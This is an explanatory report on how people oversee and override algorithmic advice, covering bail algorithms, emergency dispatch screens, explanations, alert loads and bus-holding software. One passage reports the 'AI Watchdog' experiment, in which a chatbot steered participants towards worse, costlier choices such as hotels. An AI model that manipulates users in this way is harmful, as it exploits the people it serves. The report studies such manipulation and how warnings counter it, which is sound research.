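An average across staff can hide the people whose overrides improve decisions. In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Software predicts whether each defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence, and recommends release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better.

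A judge who releases more people will generally see more misconduct, even with excellent judgement, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a judge releases 80% of defendants and 18% of those released miss court or reoffend. If the rate would have been 15% for the 80% with the lowest risk scores, the judge's overrides raised it by 3 percentage points.

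In the 2022 version of the study by Angelova and colleagues, overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The weaker judges also widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, so they were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

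The better judges had about the same override rates and years of experience as the others, so a court could not have used either to identify them. The cases they overrode also looked similar on paper. The better judges apparently differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey that NBER describes, they put more weight on factors such as substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race.

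The weaker judges, unlike the better ones, also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone accused of a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants they saw over the following work periods. A dispatcher who has just missed a cardiac arrest might similarly overreact to the next few calls, although the bail study is not direct evidence of this.

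*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with less favourable results for the software. Showing a judge its recommendations did not make bail decisions more accurate, and following them automatically would have made the decisions worse.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin software recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, and the trial counted that severity against the software. The mid-Atlantic study removed any such difference by holding the release rate constant, so it tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. An agency needs to separate disagreements about the threshold from disagreements about ranking. If operators reject alerts mainly because the threshold is too low, an administrator can raise it, but a new threshold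 won't resolve disagreements about which cases are more urgent.

Dispatch decisions are also harder to evaluate than bail decisions. The law gives the mid-Atlantic judges a single aim, to limit misconduct among the people they release, while a dispatcher must respond to the current call and keep ambulances available for the next one.

### The outcome nobody sees

To know whether an override helped, an agency would need to know what would have happened without it. If a dispatcher rejects Ambulance 12 and sends Ambulance 7, the centre learns when Ambulance 7 arrived but can only estimate when Ambulance 12 would have. If an inspector skips a restaurant, nobody learns whether it had violations. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. It tends to hide bad overrides, since the records don't show the violations an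 inspector missed by skipping a restaurant.

Random assignment offers a way round it. Suppose an inspection department has 2,000 buildings and shows inspectors the software's risk score for a randomly chosen half. In this invented example, *V* is the unknown number of buildings with violations in each half:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Visited, violations found | 90 | 120 |
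| Visited, no violations | 210 | 180 |
| Not visited, but had violations | *V* − 90 | *V* − 120 |
| Wrong decisions | *V* + 120 | *V* + 60 |

A wrong decision is a visit to a building without violations or a failure to visit one that has them. Nobody knows the total number of wrong decisions in either column. But the buildings were split into halves at random, so *V* should be about the same in both and cancels out when the department subtracts one total from the other. The difference is about 60 wrong decisions prevented by showing the score.

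Ben-Michael and colleagues proved this result in general and used it in Wisconsin, where nobody could observe how defendants would have behaved under a decision the judge did not make. The method requires that the advice affect the outcome only through the decision. If a dispatcher told the crew that the computer had marked a patient as high risk, the crew might drive faster or examine the patient differently, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the dispatcher's choice.

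An agency can use the same data to estimate only a range for how well the software would do alone, because the software would choose some buildings that no inspector visited. The range runs from the result if none of those buildings had violations to the result if all of them did. It may still be useful. In Wisconsin, such a range was narrow enough to show that the recommendations alone would have led to more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent offences than the judge made.

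The advice in Angelova and colleagues' study was not randomised, but cases reached the judges more or less by chance. When a judge releases almost everyone, few outcomes are missing, so the researchers used the pattern across stricter and more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if all defendants below a given risk score had been released. An emergency centre that gives each call to the next free call-taker could make similar comparisons, but only between call-takers on the same shift, because calls differ by time of day.

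A more direct solution is to carry out some of the rejected choices. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a hiring experiment in which an algorithm randomly overrode experienced screeners' decisions about which candidates to consider. An inspection department could similarly visit a small random sample of the buildings that both staff and software ranked lowest. An emergency centre cannot withhold ambulances at random, but a nurse could ring back a random sample of callers to whom it sent nobody.

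For some decisions, an independent record supplies most of the missing information. Denmark's cardiac arrest register lists an arrest whether or not the dispatcher recognised it. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* compared the priority given to calls with the ambulance crew's first assessment of the patient, using a set of 25,025 calls. Many centres could link the same two records routinely. But the comparison leaves out callers who never got an ambulance, and a patient's condition can change before the crew arrives.

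### Measuring overrides in a working centre

An agency can combine several methods, each of which answers a different question:

| Method | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run the software silently | How staff and software each perform alone | Does not show how staff respond to advice |
| Hide advice in a random share of cases | Whether advice improves decisions | Needs many cases |
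| Plant known errors in drills | How often staff catch wrong advice | Staff know it is a drill |
| Record reasons | Why staff accept or override | The stated reason may not be the real one |
| Compare operators and case types | Whose overrides help, and where | Each person makes few overrides |

**Silent running** comes first because it carries little risk. The software logs a recommendation for every case but shows it to nobody, and the agency later compares the log with what staff did and what happened. The agency also learns how often staff agree with the software without seeing its recommendations. In Wisconsin, the judge's decisions matched the recommendations in about 70% of cases when they were hidden and about 75% when they were visible.

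Boston obtained similar information by asking inspectors for their own choices before giving them the list. That works when staff have days to decide, but a call-taker trying to recognise a cardiac arrest has no time to record a first opinion.

Hiding the advice in randomly chosen cases is the best way to test whether it helps, but the test needs many cases. By a standard calculation, a centre that wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 65% to 70% correct decisions needs about 1,400 cases with advice and 1,400 without. If the centre hides the advice in only one case in ten, fewer callers go without it, but the test needs almost 8,000 cases in total. A large centre could collect these in weeks for a common decision, while a small one might need years. Hiding the advice is easy to justify while nobody knows whether the advice helps, but much harder once there is good evidence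 that it does.

**Drills** let an agency test how operators respond to wrong advice without endangering a caller. The Swedish study *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* shows how to build one, although it involved no AI advice. In the study, 53 call-takers each handled 26 simulated calls from trained actors, who used scripts based on real recordings. Experts had agreed beforehand on the right priority for each scenario. The call-takers chose that priority in 54% of calls with one protocol and 48% with the other.

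A centre could add software recommendations to such a drill and make some of them wrong. The rest should be right, because otherwise a dispatcher could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The errors should also resemble those the software makes. A dispatcher who catches a recommendation to send an ambulance from the wrong side of the city may still miss a subtly wrong incident code. Staff who expect planted errors will probably be more alert than usual, so a drill is likely to overstate how many errors they catch on an ordinary shift.

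Recording why operators override the software can reveal its faults. If operators cite the same closed bridge in forty overrides in a month, the agency should update the map. *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023), from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes analysing why and how often reviewers accept or reject the output as a key part of monitoring risk. But an agency should check the reasons against other records where it can. Boston's inspectors cited distance as a reason for overriding, but the location data provided little support for this.

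People may also follow advice because it can protect them from blame. Albright studied bail decisions in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with the idea that a mistake harms the judge less when it follows a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct rates.

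A centre that demands an explanation for every override and none for acceptance gives staff the same incentive. It would do better to ask for reasons in a random sample of both overrides and acceptances. The ICO's guidance says that reviewers should be able to explain either choice and be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), on automated decision-making, reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

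**Comparing operators and case types** can show where overrides help. Suppose a centre reviews 100 overrides, again with invented figures:

| Reason for the override | Corrected an error | Spoiled a right recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a road or vehicle | 27 | 3 |
| Different view of how ill the patient is | 25 | 45 |
| All overrides | 52 | 48 |

Overall, the overrides barely help, but those about roads and vehicles help a great deal, so the centre should keep them quick and easy to make. It should review the others more closely, because staff may be misjudging patients or responding to something the outcome measure omits, such as pain.

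Comparisons between individual dispatchers need more caution. If 12 of a dispatcher's 20 overrides corrected an error, the 95% confidence interval for that dispatcher's true rate runs from about 39% to 78%, a range consistent with either good or poor judgement. Even if 60 of 100 overrides corrected an error, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%. Most centres will need to pool months of data before they can distinguish one dispatcher's performance from another's. Disciplining someone over a few bad overrides would mainly teach the others to stop overriding.

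### Which cases deserve a person's attention

Staff cannot examine every recommendation equally closely, so an agency also has to decide where their attention is worth most. An obvious rule is to send a person the cases where people and software disagree most. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, show why this can waste effort. They consider decisions that depend on several factors, each of which AI can assess cheaply and a person can assess at greater cost. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about one factor is:

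value = *b*² × *u*

*u* is the variation in human assessments that the AI's assessments do not explain, and *b* is how strongly that remaining variation predicts the outcome. Suppose software always underestimates travel time by two minutes. It disagrees with the dispatcher in every case, but *u* is zero because adding two minutes corrects the error. Now suppose the software gives nearly every caller the same score for breathing difficulty, while experienced call-takers hear large differences. Then *u* is large, and if those differences predict which patients are seriously ill, a person should listen to the call.

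Tan and colleagues tested the approach on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, predicting reviewers' overall scores from ten aspects such as novelty and clarity. Predictions using human assessments of only three aspects, chosen by their rule, were almost as accurate as those using all ten. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by how much people and AI disagreed, worked substantially worse. The rule selected the same three aspects for every paper. This is encouraging for dispatch because a short, fixed checklist is much easier to use on a busy shift than one that changes with each call.

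The test was retrospective, however. A language model extracted the human assessments from existing reviews, so no reviewer had to judge three aspects in isolation. Reviewers also have weeks to read a paper. It is still unknown whether call-takers could assess a few selected factors well while software handled the rest.

If an agency finds that its staff's overrides are harmful, abolishing them could be right for some types of case. But this would also give staff less reason to learn about those cases, an effect that an audit of past decisions will not reveal. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) analyse a theoretical model in which people make an effort to learn about a case only if they have a reason to. In the model, an organisation that wants this effort is more likely to leave the decision to a person, and may even choose to invest less in making its AI reliable. The model does not describe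 dispatch, but a centre that relies on its staff to take over when the software fails has a similar reason to let them keep making some of the decisions.

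## What must the operator see?

Two people staff the critical care hub, a desk in the Welsh ambulance service's control centre in Cwmbran, south Wales. They spend much of a twelve-hour shift watching a list that receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and deciding which ones to examine more closely. They send a specialist team to about 15 of those calls. The teams travel by helicopter or fast car and can give treatment at the scene that patients normally get only in hospital. The ordinary ambulance service also handles every call, so the hub's job is to find the few patients for whom a specialist team would make a difference.

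*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* describes how staff work at a critical care dispatch hub. A researcher spent more than 50 hours at the hub and about 50 more in meetings and discussions, and recorded the staff's exchanges in detail during five shifts. The study aimed to find where software could help before anyone built it, so it does not test a tool. It shows what experienced dispatchers look at and what they think they would need in order to check a machine's proposal.

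### Three decisions at one desk

The pair are a clinician who also works in the field teams and an experienced allocator. They first decide whether to open a call. Each call appears as one line with the time, the place, the patient's approximate age, an incident code and a few words from the call-taker. The list holds about 100 calls at quiet times and can reach 250, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen. The staff open more than half of all calls.

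When staff open a call, they see the call-taker's notes and then decide whether to seek information directly from the scene. They may listen in while the caller is still talking, type questions for the call-taker to ask, or contact an ambulance crew or a bystander. Fewer than 2% of calls get this far. In most cases, the staff decide whether to send a team only after this step, and the decision also depends on who is free and whether a helicopter can fly. An update can return a call to the start at any time.

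Each step can correct errors in the information it receives from the previous one. If someone has fallen and lies under a heavy object, the call-taker may choose the scripted questions for a fall. The code will then reflect the height of the fall and leave out the crushing, which may be the greater danger. Staff who listen to the call can discover the omission, but neither a person nor software can do so from the code alone.

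Some information never enters a computer. Staff remember which hospital is short of capacity today, which team started its shift with an equipment problem, and when a busy crew is likely to be free. Official records of what a crew carries are often wrong.

The two colleagues keep each other up to date by talking. They spoke to each other or to someone outside the hub about once every two minutes. Most often they discussed the general situation, such as a team about to become available. They gave about ten such updates an hour and asked for only about three. In one busy hour, they gave each other 20 of 22 updates without being asked, but in a busy hour on another shift, with the same allocator and a different clinician, the figure was only 4 of 18, so how often staff volunteer updates varies from pair to pair.

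A colleague can time an update in a way that would be hard to match with software. Staff sitting side by side used hand signals or pointed at a screen to avoid interrupting a phone call. When they worked from different places, they often muted their shared line during other calls and then had to repeat what the colleague would otherwise have overheard.

The researchers asked whether software could carry out all three steps and give staff a list of teams to send. Staff were reluctant, and they thought human oversight would be meaningful only if the person had reviewed the information from the call. At a minimum, they wanted to see the software's reasons, the steps they would have gone through themselves, and the original evidence, reliably labelled as coming from the patient, a paramedic or a bystander. Without these, a clinician would have nothing to compare the software's conclusion to before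 approving it.

Staff also expected checking to take too long. One pointed out that a colleague can explain a judgement in a few words and answer a challenge at once, while the staff imagined software would be wordy and hard to question. They had not used the tools they were judging, and current language models may well answer more briefly than they feared. But no model can account for an equipment fault that nobody has recorded.

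The researchers conclude that software could help most with the first decision, choosing which calls to open. The data needed are already in one system and one format. A needless suggestion to open a call takes a click and a few seconds, while a needless suggestion to ring the scene takes far more staff time. Clinicians could also review a few disagreements each shift, which would give the developers regular feedback. The researchers therefore plan to add a simple score to the existing list.

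That choice has drawbacks. One line of text holds little information, and nobody can define the correct number of calls to open because it depends on how busy the desk is. A low score might also discourage staff from opening a call they would otherwise have looked at. The score would be safer if staff used it to find extra calls to open, and if someone regularly checked a sample of low-scoring calls.

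### One ambulance choice on two screens

Most dispatchers do have to decide which vehicle to send, and the Welsh staff's demands can guide the design of their screens. In an invented example, a woman has chest pain and the software proposes Ambulance 12, whose last reported position is six minutes old. A poor screen shows "Recommended: Ambulance 12. Arrival in 5 minutes. Confidence 91%" above an "Accept" button. Nothing on it would lead a dispatcher to suspect that the ambulance has moved.

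A better screen might read like this:

| Content | What the dispatcher reads |
|---|---|
| Proposal and main alternative | Send Ambulance 12, about 5 minutes away. Next: Ambulance 7, 8 minutes away |
| Facts, with source and age | Satellite position of Ambulance 12: 6 minutes old. Of Ambulance 7: 10 seconds old |
| Uncertainty | Ambulance 12 could now be 11 minutes away. Radio the crew before sending |
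| Missing information | No data on road closures since 2 p.m. |
| State of the tool | Running. Receiving positions from 13 of 14 vehicles |
| Actions so far | No vehicle sent. Second caller added to this incident 1 minute ago |
| Unresolved problems | Patient in Park Road has waited 9 minutes with no ambulance assigned |

The screen must show the alternative because a dispatcher who rejects Ambulance 12 has to send another vehicle. A dispatcher who can see Ambulance 7 knows that sending it instead would add about three minutes, if the software is right. Otherwise, they have to search for another vehicle before deciding whether to reject the proposal.

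The age of a position matters because the ambulance may have moved since. If Ambulance 12 has driven directly away from the patient for those six minutes, at the speed the software assumes, it is now 5 + 6 = 11 minutes away. In the worst case, the true travel time is the predicted time plus the age of the position. The age can change the choice only when it exceeds the gap between the two predicted times, which here is 8 − 5 = 3 minutes. If Ambulance 7 were 20 minutes away, a six-minute-old position would make no difference, and a warning about it would waste the dispatcher's attention.

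Here it does make a difference. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ambulance 12 has stayed where it was and a 40% chance that it has driven away, and that asking the crew takes 15 seconds:

| Choice | Average time to arrival |
|---|---|
| Send Ambulance 12 without asking | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 11 = 7.4 minutes |
| Send Ambulance 7 | 8 minutes |
| Ask, then send whichever is nearer | 0.25 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.45 minutes |

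The software chose the better vehicle on average, but asking the crew saves nearly another minute and avoids the 11-minute arrival. The operator would not have asked after seeing only a confidence figure of 91%. The Swedish dispatchers followed low-confidence markers almost as often as high-confidence ones, so it is probably better to state what the uncertainty could mean for the patient and what to do about it. Neither of the randomised trials in dispatch centres tested such wording.

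The source of a fact matters because, as the Welsh staff said, people at a scene differ in what they can reliably report. A report of "not breathing" calls for a different response when it comes from a bystander than when it comes from a paramedic. Vehicle positions also vary in reliability, since they may come from a satellite, a crew's radio message or an assumption that the crew has returned to its station.

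The screen can name the gaps in the software's data that are relevant to the case, though it can't list every gap. General warnings have some effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports experiments in which people classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and warning them that the AI could err reduced its influence. But the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not help the students in Skitka's study. If the screen says that road closures are missing from the data, the dispatcher at least knows what to ask.

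Copenhagen's dispatchers could not tell whether their tool was running, so a screen should show whether it is. The screen should also show the condition of the incoming data, because software can run normally on bad data, as it did in Allegheny County.

A record of what staff and software have already sent, changed or cancelled guards against duplicate assignments and helps dispatchers who have been busy elsewhere catch up. At the Welsh hub, the list may go unwatched for a few minutes to more than half an hour when both people are dealing with other calls. Calls move up or down the list when someone updates them, so returning staff must work out what is new. Marking the changes since they last looked would save them some of that work.

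The display should rank unresolved problems by urgency and keep each one visible until someone deals with it. In London's ambulance dispatch system in 1992, unranked exception messages scrolled off the top of the screen. Urgency should depend on what could happen to a patient if nobody acts, so a patient without an ambulance ranks above a crew that pressed the wrong button.

Operators have limited screen space and attention for all seven kinds of information. Each person at the Welsh hub already has at least four full-sized screens and a tablet. The proposal, the alternative and anything that could reverse the choice should be visible at once, while the rest can be a click away. The Welsh staff particularly disliked the idea of the software scrolling or taking over the screen to show its evidence, and it should not do so.

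### Do explanations help?

The better screen gives the dispatcher facts to check but no argument for choosing Ambulance 12. Recent experiments, none of them with dispatchers, provide little evidence that people notice when the reasoning they are shown is bad. Many designers would add a sentence or two of reasoning for that purpose.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation of it. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, but the explanation made them significantly more confident. An operator who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate is less likely to ask a colleague or call back.

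Explanations can also weaken a person's ability to tell good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. Explanations from a language model made people follow predictions more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, and accuracy did not improve. People also took longer to decide, and their times varied more, which matters on an emergency line because someone else may be waiting while the dispatcher reads.

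Some results are more positive. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of right advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) improved by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the experimenters presented the advice. But the experiment found no sign that explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. People who saw the advice split into parts overrode wrong advice less often, so more detail does not necessarily lead to more scrutiny. In *AI Knows Best?*, explanations mainly benefited novices, so trained dispatchers may gain less.

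A plausible reason for the mixed results is that some explanations are easier to check than others. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking advice as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. On this view, people will use an explanation if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) fits this account. It found that partial explanations made people less likely to rely on wrong suggestions in two tasks, finding the shortest route through a network and correcting short texts. In both tasks, people can check an answer by looking at the material in front of them.

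A dispatcher can easily check "Position 6 minutes old" by radioing the crew. "Ambulance 12 offers the best balance of proximity and coverage" is harder to check because it mainly restates the recommendation, and it could sound just as convincing to a dispatcher whether or not the ambulance had moved.

The wording of the advice can matter too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, a 2022 experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help in mental health crises. When a biased algorithm recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When it only flagged a feature of the situation, their decisions were as unbiased as those made without AI.

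This is a strong argument for reporting a fact, such as a threat the caller described, and letting the call-taker choose the response. But advice with little influence also does little good when it is right. A flag is probably better where the software may be socially biased and the call-taker can judge the facts, while a specific proposal is more useful when the task is to compare the travel times of 14 ambulances.

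### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who first reach their own judgement can compare the advice with it. Designers can encourage this by delaying the advice or making people ask for it, methods researchers call cognitive forcing.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make a choice first and then revise it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

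| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered nearly half of the performance people lost by using it, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Forcing made no significant difference to overall performance. The averages imply that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, which would have cancelled the benefit. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. The benefit was greater among those who enjoy effortful thinking.

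A newer trial also found that judging first helps when advice is wrong. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) randomised trainee teachers to judge classroom scenarios before or after seeing an AI recommendation. Half the recommendations were misleading. When the advice was misleading, judging first nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 1.91, 95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). When the advice was right, judging first may have slightly lowered the odds (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13), but the result is also compatible with no loss.

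Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the software errs. Suppose operators who see the advice first decide correctly 40% of the time when it is wrong and 90% when it is right (both rates are invented). Taking both of Yan's odds ratios at face value, judging first would change these rates to about 56% and 88%. That is a gain of 16 points when the software is wrong and a loss of about 2 when it is right, so overall accuracy would improve only if more than about one recommendation in nine were wrong. Judging first therefore suits a less accurate tool better than a highly accurate one, unless the accurate tool's rare mistakes are unusually harmful.

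A face-matching study with a more accurate AI is consistent with this. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, helped by software that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first of three experiments, 80 participants either saw the advice with every pair or could request it. When they could request it, they did so in about a quarter of cases, and they followed advice more when they had asked for it. Their overall accuracy did not change, because they missed correct advice when they chose not to look. Showing advice only when the software disagreed with a person's first answer did not improve overall performance either.

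A dispatch centre could use such methods only when there is time. A 30-second wait would be indefensible during a suspected cardiac arrest, but a nurse choosing between two stable patients could note a first choice before the software's marker appears. Advice may also have the most influence on decisions that leave no time for a first judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were under time pressure.

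*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested whether warnings help people resist a chatbot that steers them towards poor choices, such as a worse and more expensive hotel. The 150 participants followed the chatbot's steering in 72% of cases without a warning and 54% when a short warning appeared at the relevant moment. When they also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63%, not significantly different from either. The experiment concerned manipulative chatbots, not emergencies, but it gives a dispatch centre little reason to make dispatchers type an explanation every time a warning appears.

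AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they do not know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI and only 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with AI to 7%. At the Welsh hub, staff listen to a call or ring the scene when they recognise that they don't know yet. A ready-made suggestion could therefore discourage the checks most likely to reveal that it is wrong. Software would keep those checks in view if it proposed "call back and ask whether she is breathing normally" when the record lacks detail.

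*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes another approach, in which a person and an AI decide independently and the person never sees the AI's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. This did better than giving people AI advice in all 10 datasets the researchers examined, which came from fields such as medical diagnosis. Some of the gain may come from adding a second person rather than from keeping the judgements independent. The method would suit a desk like the Welsh hub, which already has two people, but only for decisions that can wait until both are free.

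### How many alerts can one person handle?

Even a well-ranked list of problems is useless if the problems arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. Refineries and power stations have faced this for decades. The best-known numerical guidance for their control rooms is *Alarm Systems*, published by EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants. It rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable in normal running, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, fewer than ten alarms should be manageable, though perhaps not if several need a complex response. More than 100 is definitely excessive, and operators are then likely to stop using the system.

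These figures show that alerts must be rare in a dispatch centre. The Welsh hub's list receives about 83 calls an hour, or one every 43 seconds. If one of the two staff handled every alert, software that raised an alert for just 7% of calls would use up the industrial allowance of six an hour.

Alerts can stay within the allowance and still be of little use. Copenhagen's software flagged only about 11 calls a day for the whole centre, a trivial load by the industrial standard, but the alerts were mostly false and barely changed what dispatchers did. The Welsh hub had a similar problem with a feature that let call-takers flag calls for the specialists. Call-takers struggled to recognise suitable cases, so they flagged many unsuitable calls and missed many suitable ones. The flags only gave the hub staff more to check, and the service eventually removed the feature.

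The industrial numbers also assume a different kind of work. A plant operator in normal running mostly monitors, while a dispatcher may be on the telephone when an alert appears. The time each alert takes is therefore as important as the count:

minutes needed per hour = alerts per hour × minutes per alert

Suppose a dispatcher spends 45 minutes of each hour on calls and radio messages. Six alerts that take two minutes each would fill 12 of the remaining 15 minutes. If each alert took three minutes, the dispatcher would need 18 minutes and would fall behind. Even when the hourly total fits, some alerts would wait a long time because they tend to come in clusters.

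The closest parallel to a major incident is the period after a plant upset, when one event sets off many alarms. Grouping alerts with the same cause can help in both settings, but dispatch software must group them cautiously because two calls from the same street may concern different patients.

A dispatch centre can adopt the method more safely than the numbers. It can count the alerts each person receives in every ten-minute period, especially the busiest periods, and time how long staff take to deal with each alert. If a type of alert never leads anyone to act, the centre should stop displaying it but keep it in the log.

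## What must the operator be able to change, and how?

Dispatchers need to be able to correct an ambulance's recorded position as well as reject the software's proposal. Suppose the software proposes Ambulance 12, whose position on the screen is six minutes old, and the dispatcher learns by radio that it is now 11 minutes from the patient. The dispatcher can reject the proposal and send Ambulance 7, but unless they can also correct the position, the software may propose Ambulance 12 again for the next call from the same street.

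| Power | Who needs it | How fast | What the software must do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose another action | The operator handling the case | Seconds | Free the vehicle it had proposed and recalculate its other proposals |
| Correct a wrong fact | Anyone who learns the truth, including crews | Seconds for a location, minutes for most other facts | Redo every proposal that relied on the fact, alert the people affected and keep the old entry |
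| Recall something already sent | The dispatcher | Seconds, because the vehicle is moving | Tell the crew, and put any patient left without a vehicle back in the queue |
| Pause automation for a type of case or an area | The shift supervisor | A minute or two | Stop new automatic actions, list those under way and show everyone the pause |
| Return to manual work | The shift supervisor | Minutes | Hand over a current list of incidents and vehicles |

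Much of this is standard in dispatch software. *Unified CAD Functional Requirements*, published in 2012 by APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff, gives American centres sample requirements for buying a system. Each requirement is worded "shall/should", so the buyer decides which are compulsory.

**Choosing another action** affects more than one case. In APCO International's list, dispatchers can "accept, override or ignore" recommendations about where idle ambulances should wait. Ignoring one of these does little immediate harm, but ignoring a proposal for a waiting patient leaves that patient without an ambulance, so the software should keep that proposal on the screen. The list also covers dispatchers diverting a crew from a minor incident to a serious one. The software then returns the minor incident to the queue automatically, so nobody has to remember it.

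Operators should be able to **correct almost any fact** in the record. Under APCO International's list, users can change all but a few fields, such as automatic time stamps and the operator's identity. The software notifies the other people working on the incident and stores the old entry with the time and the name of whoever replaced it. Arizona State University Police Department's *CAD Functional Requirements* also lets staff override a time stamp if the software marks it as a manual entry and logs when they made the change. That is a sensible compromise, since a crew may press a button late but managers also use these stamps to judge response times.

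Corrections can also conflict with automatic data. If a dispatcher enters Ambulance 12's true position and a delayed satellite report then arrives, the software should keep whichever observation is newer, even if it received the other one last.

**Recalling a vehicle** is much easier than taking back a public warning, but it works only if the crew gets the message. If the software counts an ambulance as free as soon as a dispatcher presses "Cancel", it may assign a second patient to a crew still driving to the first. The software should wait for the crew to acknowledge the cancellation before counting the ambulance as free, or at least show the dispatcher that the crew hasn't acknowledged it.

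**Pausing automation** is the right response when one cause makes many proposals wrong. If a flood closes half the roads in a district, correcting travel times call by call is impractical. APCO International's list includes special rules for flooded areas and civil disturbances, and an option for dispatchers to switch to reduced responses when resources run low. These features change the automatic proposals without stopping them, so a centre that lets software send vehicles without review needs a separate way to pause it.

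A pause also creates work for staff. If the software had been sending 20 ambulances an hour in that district and a person needs two minutes for each choice, the pause adds 40 minutes of work every hour. This is a good reason to pause one district rather than the whole city, and to give the decision to a supervisor who can move staff. The pause should also have a review time, so that it isn't forgotten and left in place for weeks.

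**Returning to manual work** must not depend on the software that is failing. A second computer can save the open incidents and last known vehicle positions every few minutes, ready to print. The shift supervisor should be able to switch to manual work without waiting for the supplier to diagnose the fault. Switching back to the software matters too, since London's staff needed four hours to restore normal working in 2017 after the system had recovered.

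### Holding buses in Chicago

A late bus has more people to pick up at each stop and falls further behind, while the bus after it has fewer and catches up. Supervisors can break this pattern by holding a bus at a stop. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao, 2025) describes two pilots in which software advised supervisors at the Chicago Transit Authority (CTA) on how long to hold each bus.

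A simple rule for this evens out the gaps between buses:

hold = (gap behind − gap ahead) / 2, or zero if the result is negative

The gap ahead is the time since the previous bus reached the stop, and the gap behind is the predicted time until the next one arrives. If the gap behind is 10 minutes and the gap ahead is 4, the hold is 3 minutes, after which both gaps are 7. If the gaps are reversed, the result is −3 and the bus leaves at once, because waiting would widen the larger gap.

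Replacing gaps of 4 and 10 minutes with two gaps of 7 would cut the average wait from about 4.1 minutes to 3.5 for passengers who turn up without checking a timetable. But people already on the bus would lose 3 minutes. The simple rule doesn't include their delay, so it holds a full bus as long as an empty one.

The pilots also used a model that accounts for these passengers. The researchers trained it on a simulated bus route, with travel times and passenger journeys based on real records. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries many actions and learns to favour those that score best. The model could choose a hold in steps of 30 seconds. Its score rose when passengers waited less and fell when a hold made them wait or ride longer.

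Once trained, the model estimated the value of each possible hold and recommended the best. It based its estimates on the gaps ahead of and behind the bus, the gap in front of the previous bus, the stop's place on the route, and the likely numbers of people on board and boarding. The software had no live passenger counts, so it estimated these numbers from past averages and the current gap.

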